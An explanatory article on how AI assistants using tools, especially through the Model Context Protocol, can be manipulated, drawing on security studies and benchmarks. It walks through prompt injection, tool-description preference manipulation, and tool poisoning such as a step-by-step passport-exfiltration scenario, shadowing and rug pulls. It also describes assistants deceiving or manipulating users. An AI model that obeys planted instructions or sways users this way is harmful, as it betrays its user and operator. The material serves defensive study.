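# Manipulation risks in AI assistants and their tools: how severity is rated and when it rises

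## What manipulation means and how an assistant uses tools

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It answers a person and may also act for them through tools, which are pieces of software that search a database, send a message or make a payment. An outsider can manipulate the assistant by planting text in an email or on a web page that steers it away from what its user asked for. The assistant can also manipulate its user, by influencing them in ways that bypass their judgement instead of informing it. Computer security specialists mostly study the first kind of manipulation, while philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, safety researchers at AI companies study the second. The two fields define "manipulation" slightly differently and grade its harm on different scales.

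Suppose a travel company runs a travel assistant with three tools: one reads the customer's email, one searches for flights, and one makes bookings on the customer's card. The company is the operator, the business that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions. The customer is the user. An outside firm supplies the flight search tool and wrote its tool description, the text the model reads to learn what the tool does and when to use it.

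### One request from start to finish

The user asks the assistant to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon for under 300 euros and says the dates are somewhere in the email.

Before the model produces a word, the company's software combines the operator's instructions, the definitions of all three tools and the user's message into the text that the model will read. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds a single opening text (the "system prompt") from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any operator instructions. A tool definition is short. The one for the flight search would contain a name, a sentence or two of description, and a list of inputs such as departure city, destination and date.

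The model then continues this text with either an ordinary answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here, a sensible first request would name the email tool and give "Lisbon conference" as the search term. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, and a program outside the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

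The conference organiser's email is now part of the same text as the user's message. The model rereads it all, takes the dates from the email and writes a request to the flight search. The search returns a list of offers, which is also added to the text. The model picks one, writes a booking request and, once the confirmation arrives, replies to the user.

By the end, the operator, the flight-search firm, the user, the conference organiser and the airlines whose offers came back have all contributed to the text. The user wrote one sentence of it and may see little more than that sentence and the reply.

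### The Model Context Protocol

Many assistants now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. About a year later, one marketplace listed more than 18,000 MCP servers (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*). The latest version is the specification of 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

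MCP has three parts. The host is the application the user deals with, here the travel company's app. The server is the supplier's program, which offers one or more tools. The client is a component of the host that connects to exactly one server, so a travel assistant with three suppliers runs three clients. The client requests a list of tools from its server, which returns their definitions. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the host.

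The host keeps the full conversation. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers. The flight-search firm therefore cannot see the user's mailbox. But this isolation does much less to limit what a server can add to the text the model reads. The firm's tool description enters the same text as the email, and the model also reads it when deciding how to use the email tool.

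Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show which tools the model can reach and ask for confirmation. It has a stricter rule for annotations, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. Annotations are optional labels by which a supplier declares, for instance, that its tool only reads data. A server can label its tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project pointed out in a post on such labels. Tool descriptions have less protection, because the specification does not require clients to check them at all, and Huang and colleagues describe clients handing them to the model without validation.

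According to the same post from the Model Context Protocol project, a tool has no fixed level of risk, which matters for any rating of severity. An email search is harmless or dangerous depending on what else the assistant can do in the same session. The travel assistant has both an email search and a tool that spends money.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from information

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model by inserting malicious instructions into the conversation. In the travel assistant example, the attacker could be anyone who emails the user. If the planted text is in a tool's description or other metadata, security researchers call it tool poisoning.

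Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading because the two can't be fixed the same way. A database engine treats commands and stored data differently, so programmers can send user input through a channel that the engine will never execute, whatever the input contains. A language model has no such channel. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text before it, and it processes an operator's instruction and a sentence in a stranger's email in the same way.

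To mark the difference, developers wrap each stretch of text in a label that gives its role, such as system, user or tool output, and train the model to rank those roles. The model is supposed to treat tool output as information and never as a command. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activations preserve these labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role labels, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the activations. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the trace that the label leaves. They then applied it to passages whose style and label disagreed. Text that read like a user's message but was labelled as tool output still registered mainly as user text.

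Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through ordinary prompt injection, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most. The method gives direct evidence only about models whose internals researchers can access. Still, Ye and colleagues' measurements fit David C's account, which he based on how the technology works.

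However, when the same researchers hid a plain command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in no more than 2% of runs, though one did so in 26%. Ye and colleagues think training has taught models to recognise familiar attacks more than to keep track of who is speaking. They cite earlier work in which human testers who could revise their attempts reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

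David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and he prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, someone who cannot charge a user's card could email the user's travel assistant, which can, and trick it into doing so. On this view, designers should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the assistant can then do.

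### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

People who write about prompt injection say that an attacker "manipulates" or "tricks" the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a con artist talks an employee into something, and an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some callers will lie to the worker, and the employer caps the refunds because it expects some of the lies to work. The analogy is useful for design, but philosophers' definitions of manipulation assume a person who has beliefs and an autonomy that someone could violate. Prompt injection doesn't require assuming that the model has either.

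*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adapted those definitions to the output of AI systems. It defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist, and divides it into two forms.

- *Rational persuasion* is output likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
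- *Manipulation* is output likely to have the same effects by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

Deception is the kind of manipulation that instils a false belief, but much manipulation involves no falsehood. If the travel assistant tells the user that the morning flight is 80 euros cheaper and lands an hour before the conference opens, and both claims are true and relevant, that is rational persuasion. If it warns that only one seat is left when there are forty, that is deception. If it has noticed that the user is an anxious traveller and dwells on how dreadful it would be to miss the opening session, that is manipulation, even if every sentence is accurate.

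Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, adopt this scheme but change the wording. They define manipulation as "deliberately" getting round or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. The 2024 definition of manipulative output does not mention intent and is based on what the output is likely to do. An assistant that makes up the "one seat left" warning by mistake would seem to count as manipulative under the 2024 wording, but under the 2026 wording someone would first have to settle whether a language model does anything deliberately. The difference matters less in practice because the later paper's experiments with human participants count manipulative cues in the model's messages, which requires no view on what the model intended.

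The two forms of persuasion are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client about his body in the same conversation.

Both papers distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* lies in the manipulation itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate, whether or not the person gives in. *Outcome harm* occurs when the person changes a belief or a course of action and is worse off as a result. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. If an assistant frightens an anxious traveller into buying the cheapest and best flight, the traveller suffers only process harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still have a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of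 someone who follows sound advice about a nutritious meal and serves it to a child with an allergy nobody knew about.

Prompt injection fits only half of this scheme. If the model has no autonomy to violate, steering it is wrong only because of the effects on people, and a rater can judge it only by those effects. When the target is a person, the rater must also decide whether a failed attempt should affect the severity rating.

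### Three routes to harm

*An outsider steers the model.* Someone sends the user an email with planted instructions, and the travel assistant follows them, forwarding the user's itinerary to a stranger or booking an unwanted ticket. The outsider doesn't need to persuade the user of anything, and the user may not even be watching.

*A steered model misleads its user.* OpenAI gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to research apartments, where planted text in one listing gets the assistant to recommend it over better ones. The same could happen in the flight search. The assistant takes no forbidden action, but the user is harmed by acting on its advice. The user has little reason to suspect that advice, since it comes from the assistant and not from the landlord or the airline.

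*An assistant sways its user with no outsider involved.* The operator's instructions may cause this, for example if the travel company has told the assistant to push the flights that pay the best commission. A habit from training may also cause it, such as flattery or agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. El-Sayed and colleagues list both habits among the features that help AI systems win trust.

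Any of the parties can be the culprit or the victim. The user is the obvious victim, but a user who lies to the assistant about a cancelled flight to get a refund is the culprit, and the operator loses money. A tool supplier can write a description that diverts bookings or private data to itself. It can also be a victim if a rival's wording takes its business or an attacker breaks into its server, which Huang and colleagues include in their threat model. Sometimes the supplier is neither culprit nor victim, and its search tool just returns a sentence that an airline wrote. An operator that uses its own standing instructions against its customers is awkward for security teams because it has not broken into anything. There may be no technical flaw to report, even though the customer is no better off than if a stranger had planted the text.

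## How tool descriptions win the assistant's choice

A tool supplier can profit from an assistant without breaking into anything. When two suppliers offer tools that do the same job, the model chooses between them based on the descriptions the suppliers write.

Suppose the travel company connects two booking tools from rival suppliers. Unless the operator adds reviews, failure rates or a record of earlier bookings, the model can compare the tools only by their definitions. The model predicts the name of the tool it will call the same way it predicts any other word, so a sentence praising one tool can make it more likely to produce that tool's name, whether or not the praise is true.

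An assistant can strongly favor one of two tools even when neither description praises its tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave two models pairs of tools that differed only in a digit at the end of the name. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, correctly used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 76.7% and zero.

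Preference manipulation means wording a tool's description so that the model picks that tool over its rivals. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol, lists several common forms. A supplier can stuff the description with search terms, add labels such as "recommended" or "most secure", or match the text to common user requests. The assistant still does the job the user asked for, which separates this practice from hiding commands in a description.

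### One added sentence

In their main experiment, Faghih and colleagues took requests from a public benchmark of tool use, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. GPT-4.1 would use each of two identical tools in about 47% of cases. When the researchers added one sentence to the copy's description, claiming that it was the most effective tool for the purpose and asking the model to call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used the copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%.

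They repeated the test with milder edits and ten models. The averages were as follows.

| Edit to the description | Edited tool used | Original tool used |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be best and asks for calls | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Claims active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| Names a well-known company or person | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| Adds a usage example | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| Cites large user numbers | 51.8% | 43.6% |
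| Makes the text longer | 48.1% | 39.0% |
| Adopts a professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% |

The two columns don't add up to 100% because a model sometimes calls neither tool correctly and sometimes calls both, which with a booking tool could mean two tickets. Seven of the ten models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the averages are weaker evidence about the large commercial models that most assistants run on. The effect of an edit also varies by model. Naming Google as the developer gave the edited tool a lead of 66.7% to 46.5% with GPT-4.1 but had no visible effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

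### Descriptions written like advertisements

A description that calls its own tool the best is easy for a human reviewer to spot. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether subtler wording would work as well. The tests covered five models and eight kinds of MCP server, including weather, web search and currency prices. In each test, the model chose between one manipulated server and five others with the same function. A model choosing at random would pick the manipulated server one time in six, or 16.67%.

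The direct version of the attack either starts the description with a sentence calling the tool the best in the world or puts the word "best" in front of the tool's name. With the added sentence, the assistant chose the tool every time in almost all settings. Changing only the name usually had the same effect, although GPT-4o sometimes chose the renamed tool less often than the one-in-six baseline.

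The second version uses advertising techniques. GPT-4o rewrites the description in one of four styles: expert endorsement, emotional appeal, exaggeration or subliminal suggestion. A genetic algorithm then refines the text over five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o alters the candidate descriptions, combines pairs of them, and selects the ten most appealing ones that avoid obvious exaggeration. The finished text can be very bland. For example, one description of a clock tool contains little more than a promise to give the current date and time "with precision".

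Averaged over the four styles, the manipulated server won 92% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% with DeepSeek-V3, 74% with Qwen3, 63% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% with GPT-4o. Expert endorsement worked best overall, reaching 95% or more with every model except GPT-4o (22.5%). When five language models judged whether descriptions looked suspicious, they flagged 37.5% of those with the "best in the world" sentence and 10% of the unedited originals, but at most 5% of the refined advertisements.

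These percentages are less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues calculated the one-in-six baseline rather than measuring it, and the position effect that Faghih and colleagues found gives some reason to doubt that six equivalent servers would be chosen equally often. For most servers, the ten test requests differed only in a single detail, such as the city in a question about the weather. That is close to asking one question ten times, and it probably explains why so many of the individual results are exactly 0% or 100%. GPT-4o chose the emotional style for every clock server request, but for no more than 20% of the requests for any other server.

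Promotion may also stop working when everyone does it. In a smaller test with the clock server, Wang and colleagues gave each model six manipulated descriptions and two plain ones. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a plain one every time, and the reason given in their output was a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated ones. The test covered only one kind of server, but it suggests that a supplier gains most by promoting its tool when its rivals don't promote theirs.

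### Getting onto the shortlist

An assistant with three tools can read every description, but one with hundreds may first use a retriever, a separate program that compares the user's request with each tool's text and passes only the closest matches to the model. A supplier then has to get its tool onto this shortlist and get the model to choose it.

ToolHijacker is an attack that optimises a tool's description to bias the retrieval step, according to the survey of earlier work in *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues add that ToolHijacker's inventors tried it both with and without access to the target system's inner workings. An attacker with access can compute which changes of wording bring the description closer to the target requests, while one without it has to work from guesses or from a similar system.

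This is similar to search engine optimisation, in which website owners adjust their pages to rank higher. Stuffing a description with search terms is an old technique in that field. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers hid instructions in web pages, in text the same colour as the background, to make a language model with web search favour those pages. The main difference is that someone using a search engine usually sees a list and can skip the first result, while the travel assistant's user may see only a confirmed booking and never learn that there was a second supplier.

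### Tests on newer models

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) ran a similar contest with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7 Max and two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. A legitimate tool fetched and stored a dataset, and a rival tool accepted the same inputs but had an unrelated name. In one condition, the rival's description copied the legitimate tool's. In another, the researchers added claims of approval and security, such as being officially verified. Each model made 50 choices per condition.

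| Model | Chose rival, copied description | Chose rival, claims added | Asked the user, claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 42% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 50% | 0% |

The effects look smaller than in 2025, but the rival started at a disadvantage. Its name had nothing to do with datasets, and half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. It therefore started near zero, whereas the edited tools in the earlier experiments started level with their competitors. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the test with five other unrelated names, GPT-5.4 chose the rival in 25% of trials on average, ranging from never to often depending on the name. So there is little evidence that the problem has gone away in newer models, except perhaps in Claude Sonnet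 5, which never picked the rival under an unrelated name and sometimes asked the user to decide.

When the rival tool copied both the name and the description and added no claims, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it in every trial. The wording didn't favour it, so its position might be the reason. Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user 94% of the time.

### Promotion as the first step of another attack

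A malicious supplier can use promotion to get its tool called and then do damage through it. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested preference manipulation only as a way to set up another attack. They added the "best in the world" sentence to a malicious tool, combined this with a second attack, and offered the tool to ten models alongside a harmless equivalent. The combination succeeded in 30.38% of runs when the tool returned a fake error message containing a command, 32.44% when it returned a message made to look as if it came from the user, and 42.50% when it had an extra input asking for information the task didn't require.

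None of these figures measures how often a model selected the promoted tool, since a model can choose the tool and then ignore the command. GPT-5, for example, readily chose the tool but rarely followed the command. Its rates for the three combinations were 1.25%, zero and 86.25%. The last attack can succeed only if the model calls the malicious tool, so GPT-5 must have called it in at least 86.25% of those runs.

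Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same contests without the promotional sentence. The nearest comparison is a malicious tool with the ordinary description and a version number added to its name. Paired with the fake error message, it succeeded in 14.62% of runs, about half the rate of the promoted tool.

### What the shift is worth, and to whom

Suppose the travel assistant makes 10,000 bookings a month, and the supplier that handles each booking earns a 10-euro commission. The two booking tools are equally good and alternate at the top of the list, so each supplier gets 5,000 bookings and earns 50,000 euros a month.

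The second supplier now adds the sentence that Faghih and colleagues tested. If the assistant behaves like GPT-4.1, which chose the edited tool 78.3% of the time and the original 10.5%, the second supplier gets about 88% of the bookings. That gives it 8,800 bookings and 88,000 euros, against 12,000 euros for its rival, a shift of 38,000 euros a month. Claiming 100,000 users has a much weaker effect on GPT-4.1 (57.9% for the edited tool against 45.0% for the original) and would shift about 6,000 euros.

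The rival supplier bears nearly all of this loss. The operator may lose too, depending on its contracts. If the first supplier passes on 3 euros of each commission to the operator and the second passes on 2, the operator loses 3,800 euros a month and may have trouble finding out why. The user gets the same flight at the same fare.

Wang and colleagues estimated that the direct attack could divert about $248,000 a year among five web search servers, but their figure contains an arithmetic error. For the largest server, they assume 1,700 paying users, each making ten calls a day at half a cent per call. That comes to about $31,000 a year, but they give $310,250. Correcting the error cuts the total to about a third. The estimate also rests on guesses about how many people pay and how many rival servers they install, so it is best read as evidence that the sums were still small in 2025.

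### Where marketing ends

Some of the edits to tool descriptions that win selections are good practice. According to Faghih and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol recommends usage examples, which help a model fill in the inputs correctly. Yet adding an example gave a tool a bigger advantage, on average, than citing large user numbers. An operator therefore can't judge from the size of the advantage whether the wording was fair.

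It is more useful to ask what information the sentence gives. A true statement about what the tool does, or who maintains it, gives information that a careful human buyer might also want. A false claim of expert endorsement is deceptive, and Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write this kind of claim, disguising a product description as third-party advice. A request to call the tool whenever possible gives no information about the tool. It targets the model's tendency to follow instructions and would look odd in a brochure for people. Vague superlatives are harder to judge because human buyers have learned to discount them, but models, on this evidence, often have not.

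It is less clear whether the user is harmed when the chosen tool works just as well. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 completed 78.9% of requests correctly with the most effective edit applied and 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical, a small difference. If two tools are equivalent, any choice between them is arbitrary, so picking the better advertised one is no worse for the user than picking the first on the list. A security team therefore has good reason to rate preference manipulation low when it has no other consequences.

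The argument depends on the tools being equivalent, and a supplier can write the same sentence about a worse one. How much worse a tool could be and still be chosen is mostly unknown, because these experiments compared matching tools. The closest evidence comes from Anbiaee and colleagues, who tested a rival tool with an unrelated name and inputs that didn't suit the task. None of the five models ever selected it, even with claims of official approval. Wording apparently doesn't get a tool chosen when it plainly can't do the job. A more realistic worry is a booking tool that works but charges 15 euros more per ticket, which the user would pay because of the supplier's wording.

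## How instructions hidden in tool descriptions redirect an assistant

A supplier can use a tool's description to give the assistant instructions as well as to praise the tool. Putting instructions there is called tool poisoning, a name that comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a developer of security software for AI agents.

### From the supplier's text to an unwanted action

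Suppose the firm that runs the travel assistant's flight search wants customers' passport numbers. It keeps the search working but adds a "notes" input and a sentence in the tool's description saying the search needs the traveller's passport details. The attack then runs as follows.

1. The travel company's app connects to the firm's server and asks for its tools. The server returns the definition, including the added sentence.
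2. The app copies the definition into the text that the model reads. The user sees the tool's name and perhaps a short summary.
3. The user asks for a flight to Lisbon. The model reads the request together with the description and treats the passport details as a requirement of the search.
4. The model searches the user's email, finds a passport number, and writes it into the "notes" input.
5. The app sends the search to the firm's server, passport number included. The server returns real flights, and the assistant's reply mentions only those.

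The assistant had permission to make every call in this sequence, so the firm didn't need access to the mailbox and never had it.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a popular coding assistant, using a tool described to users as only adding two numbers. The tool's full description contained instructions for the model to read a file of credentials for other services and the user's private login keys, pass them along in an extra input, and talk about arithmetic in the meantime. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window didn't show the full input.

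Three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* pointed out that the attack begins before the user has a tool call to approve. The Model Context Protocol relies on users consenting to tool calls, but a tool's description influences the model from step 2 onwards. In the security firm's example, a tool that supposedly described the user's computer got several assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, to add a harmful prefix to commands they gave through other tools. The prefix opened the user's home folder to everyone on the machine. The protocol keeps servers from communicating with each other, but Trail of Bits noted that a malicious server can have the model relay its messages.

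### Changed descriptions, shadowing and tools that never run

Security researchers have names for several variants of tool poisoning. They overlap, because each name picks out a different feature of the attack.

- In a *rug pull*, the supplier changes the description after the user or operator has approved the tool. The flight-search firm could behave well for six months and add the sentence about passports in the seventh. Invariant Labs compared this to software packages that turn malicious in an update.
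- In *shadowing*, one tool's description changes how the assistant uses another tool. The flight-search description could say that every booking must list a certain contact address, and the booking tool would then send confirmations to the firm.
- In *implicit poisoning*, the assistant never calls the poisoned tool at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, contrast this with explicit poisoning, in which the assistant has to call the suspicious tool and a monitor can catch it doing so.

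The passport example is explicit because the data leaves through the search itself. The false contact address is an example of shadowing, and it is also implicit if the user books a flight without searching first. A supplier could also add the false address as a rug pull.

Invariant Labs tested shadowing by connecting Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained an instruction for the model to send all email to the attacker's address. Cursor complied even when the user had named a different recipient, and it showed the changed address only in the inputs of the email tool call. A record of which tools ran would have listed only the trusted email tool.

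### The first large benchmark

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it works. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that tested advertising in tool descriptions, built 1,348 test cases for *MCPTox* from 353 real tools on 45 working MCP servers. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tools it called and with what inputs. An attack counted as successful if the model used a genuine tool to do what the poisoned description demanded, so the benchmark covers only implicit poisoning.

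The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 model settings, with the highest rate, 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, altered one input of a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks are harder for a model to detect because the call itself still matches the user's request.

The models hardly ever refused. The highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the hidden instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts this as a failure because the attack is no longer stealthy, but the user would be no safer.

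MCPTox also tested whether tool poisoning is just prompt injection in a new place. The researchers took commands others had written to plant in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b, these worked in at most 0.1% of cases, while MCPTox's own descriptions worked in 41.8% with the model's reasoning mode on. A command in a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description comes much earlier, among many others. The researchers think the model therefore has no particular moment to act on a bare command in a description. A test that plants commands only in tool results is thus a poor guide to tool poisoning, and the reverse is probably true.

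Turning off reasoning mode cut the attack success rate from 41.8% to 14.0% for Qwen3-8b and from 58.5% to 23.7% for the larger Qwen3-32b. MCPTox explains the drop by arguing that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Newer measurements only partly support this.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

MCPTox recorded the calls that models requested but did not establish what harm those calls would have done. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the tools and watched for stolen data. They also asked whether an assistant's framework protects it. A framework is a library of ready-made code for building assistants, and one of its jobs is to pass tool descriptions from the server to the model.

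The study covered eleven frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, and a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers combined these 12 configurations with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, which makes 9,720 combinations, or "cells". They put the attack in a tool description in 26 of the scenarios and elsewhere in the rest, such as in the descriptions of a tool's inputs or the results the tool returned.

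In each cell, the assistant connected to two servers. The legitimate one had five tools for handling files and exchanging data over the web, and the malicious one supplied the poisoned material. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder and set up a web server that stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. They then gave the assistant a harmless task.

After excluding 505 cells for errors or unsupported combinations, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215, or 22.9%. A second complete run came within 0.1 percentage points of this rate, so chance has little effect on the average.

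### What counts as a success

A "success" in this study can mean anything from an attempted call to a proven theft. Shaikh and Montaruli sort the 2,113 cells by the strongest evidence in each.

| Strongest evidence | Cells | Share of scored cells |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached the attacker's web server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
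| The assistant made a harmful call, but nothing reached the web server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

The 2.8% theft rate is a minimum. In 1,067 of the cells in the last row, the assistant put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools were stubs, which record the call and return a reply without sending anything over the web. With a real tool, the attacker would have received whatever the assistant put into the call. The paper doesn't report how many of these calls carried the secret, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.8%, if none did, to about 14%, if all did.

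In most of the other cells in that row (290), the assistant read the planted file but didn't try to send it anywhere. The user hadn't asked it to read the file, but doing so is much less harmful than theft. Anyone rating severity should therefore be careful with the 22.9%, because it measures how often an assistant took a step the attacker wanted.

### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered more than anything else in the study.

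| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
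| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's three newest models are all below 2%, and its older ones are above 12%. Mistral Large 3, however, is about twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. More capable models evidently aren't always easier to attack, although MCPTox might suggest they are, and newer models aren't always safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause of these differences is how much each developer invests in training its models to resist attacks. They add that their scenarios are based on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks. An attacker with a new method might succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

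DeepSeek-R1's low rate is suspicious because the same model was among the most vulnerable in MCPTox, at 70.9%. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completes its task when there is no attack, and a model that rarely calls a tool successfully would look very resistant. That explanation would fit another result, which is that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 each had the same attack success rate in nine frameworks. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing either model for its security.

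Claude Opus 4.8 openly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Only ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. An operator who checks only what an assistant writes about a suspicious tool could easily miss such a call.

### What frameworks contribute

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all the frameworks and found none with an intentional defence against poisoned descriptions. Each passes the supplier's text to the model unchecked. Nine of the twelve configurations had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1% across all models. Vendors and maintainers rejected all five of the study's vulnerability reports.

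The other three differ for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI's figure was 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reuse a genuine tool's name. AG2's was 4.6% because its component for executing calls rarely completed the call that would have sent the data out. The model still issued that call, so connecting the tools another way could let it through. The figure for smolagents was the highest of the three, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to get around training based on the usual format.

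The researchers' own code also affected the comparison. For five frameworks, it merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious version whenever names clashed, because the software would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. Some of those frameworks might have done better in the name-clash scenarios without this change. Similar averages can also hide large differences for a single model. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar configurations, so an operator should test the exact combination it plans to use.

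Success also varied by type of attack. Attacks that targeted the inputs of a tool call succeeded most often, at 51.9%, which agrees with MCPTox. Instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked. But each of these results comes from a single scenario, while the 27.2% success rate for poisoned descriptions in general comes from 26 scenarios.

### Whether poisoning lasts through a long task

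Most of these tests give the assistant one short job. Zhou and colleagues examined whether a poisoned description still works late in a long job, a property they called persistence. They define an attack as ε-persistent if the assistant selects the malicious tool with probability at least ε in every round where the attack's trigger is present. For example, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time in its least successful such round has a persistence of 0.9.

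The researchers gave assistants a 20-round task with a genuine search tool and a malicious tool disguised as a translator. The translator's description included an instruction to use it whenever a certain piece of garbled text appeared. The researchers planted that text in a search result in one round, from round 2 to round 20, and tested each position 20 times. Qwen-2.5-7B did not follow the instruction, even in the early rounds. Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in the early rounds and almost never did after that. The description stayed in the model's context throughout, so the attack faded because more text had accumulated around it.

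The researchers suspected that the models never connected the garbled text with the instruction because their reasoning did not mention the text. To test this, they inserted a few words about corrupted text at the start of the model's reasoning, and persistence for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from zero to about 0.9. Their attack, SEAL, searches for a trigger that gets the model to write such words unprompted. They report that the attack works in seven kinds of long task and carries over to other models.

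A crude poisoned description may therefore be less dangerous in a long task than in short tests. This offers little protection against an attacker willing to do the extra work. The clearest figures also come from Qwen-2.5 models, which are well behind current ones.

### Scanning descriptions

The obvious countermeasure is to inspect descriptions before the model reads them. Invariant Labs released a scanner for this purpose, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), ten days after naming the attack.

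Shaikh and Montaruli built and tested a simple scanner that looked for phrases typical of instructions, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%), all of them through the phrase search. Of the 25 it missed, some put the attack somewhere other than the description, and others phrased the instruction as company policy or wrote it in another language.

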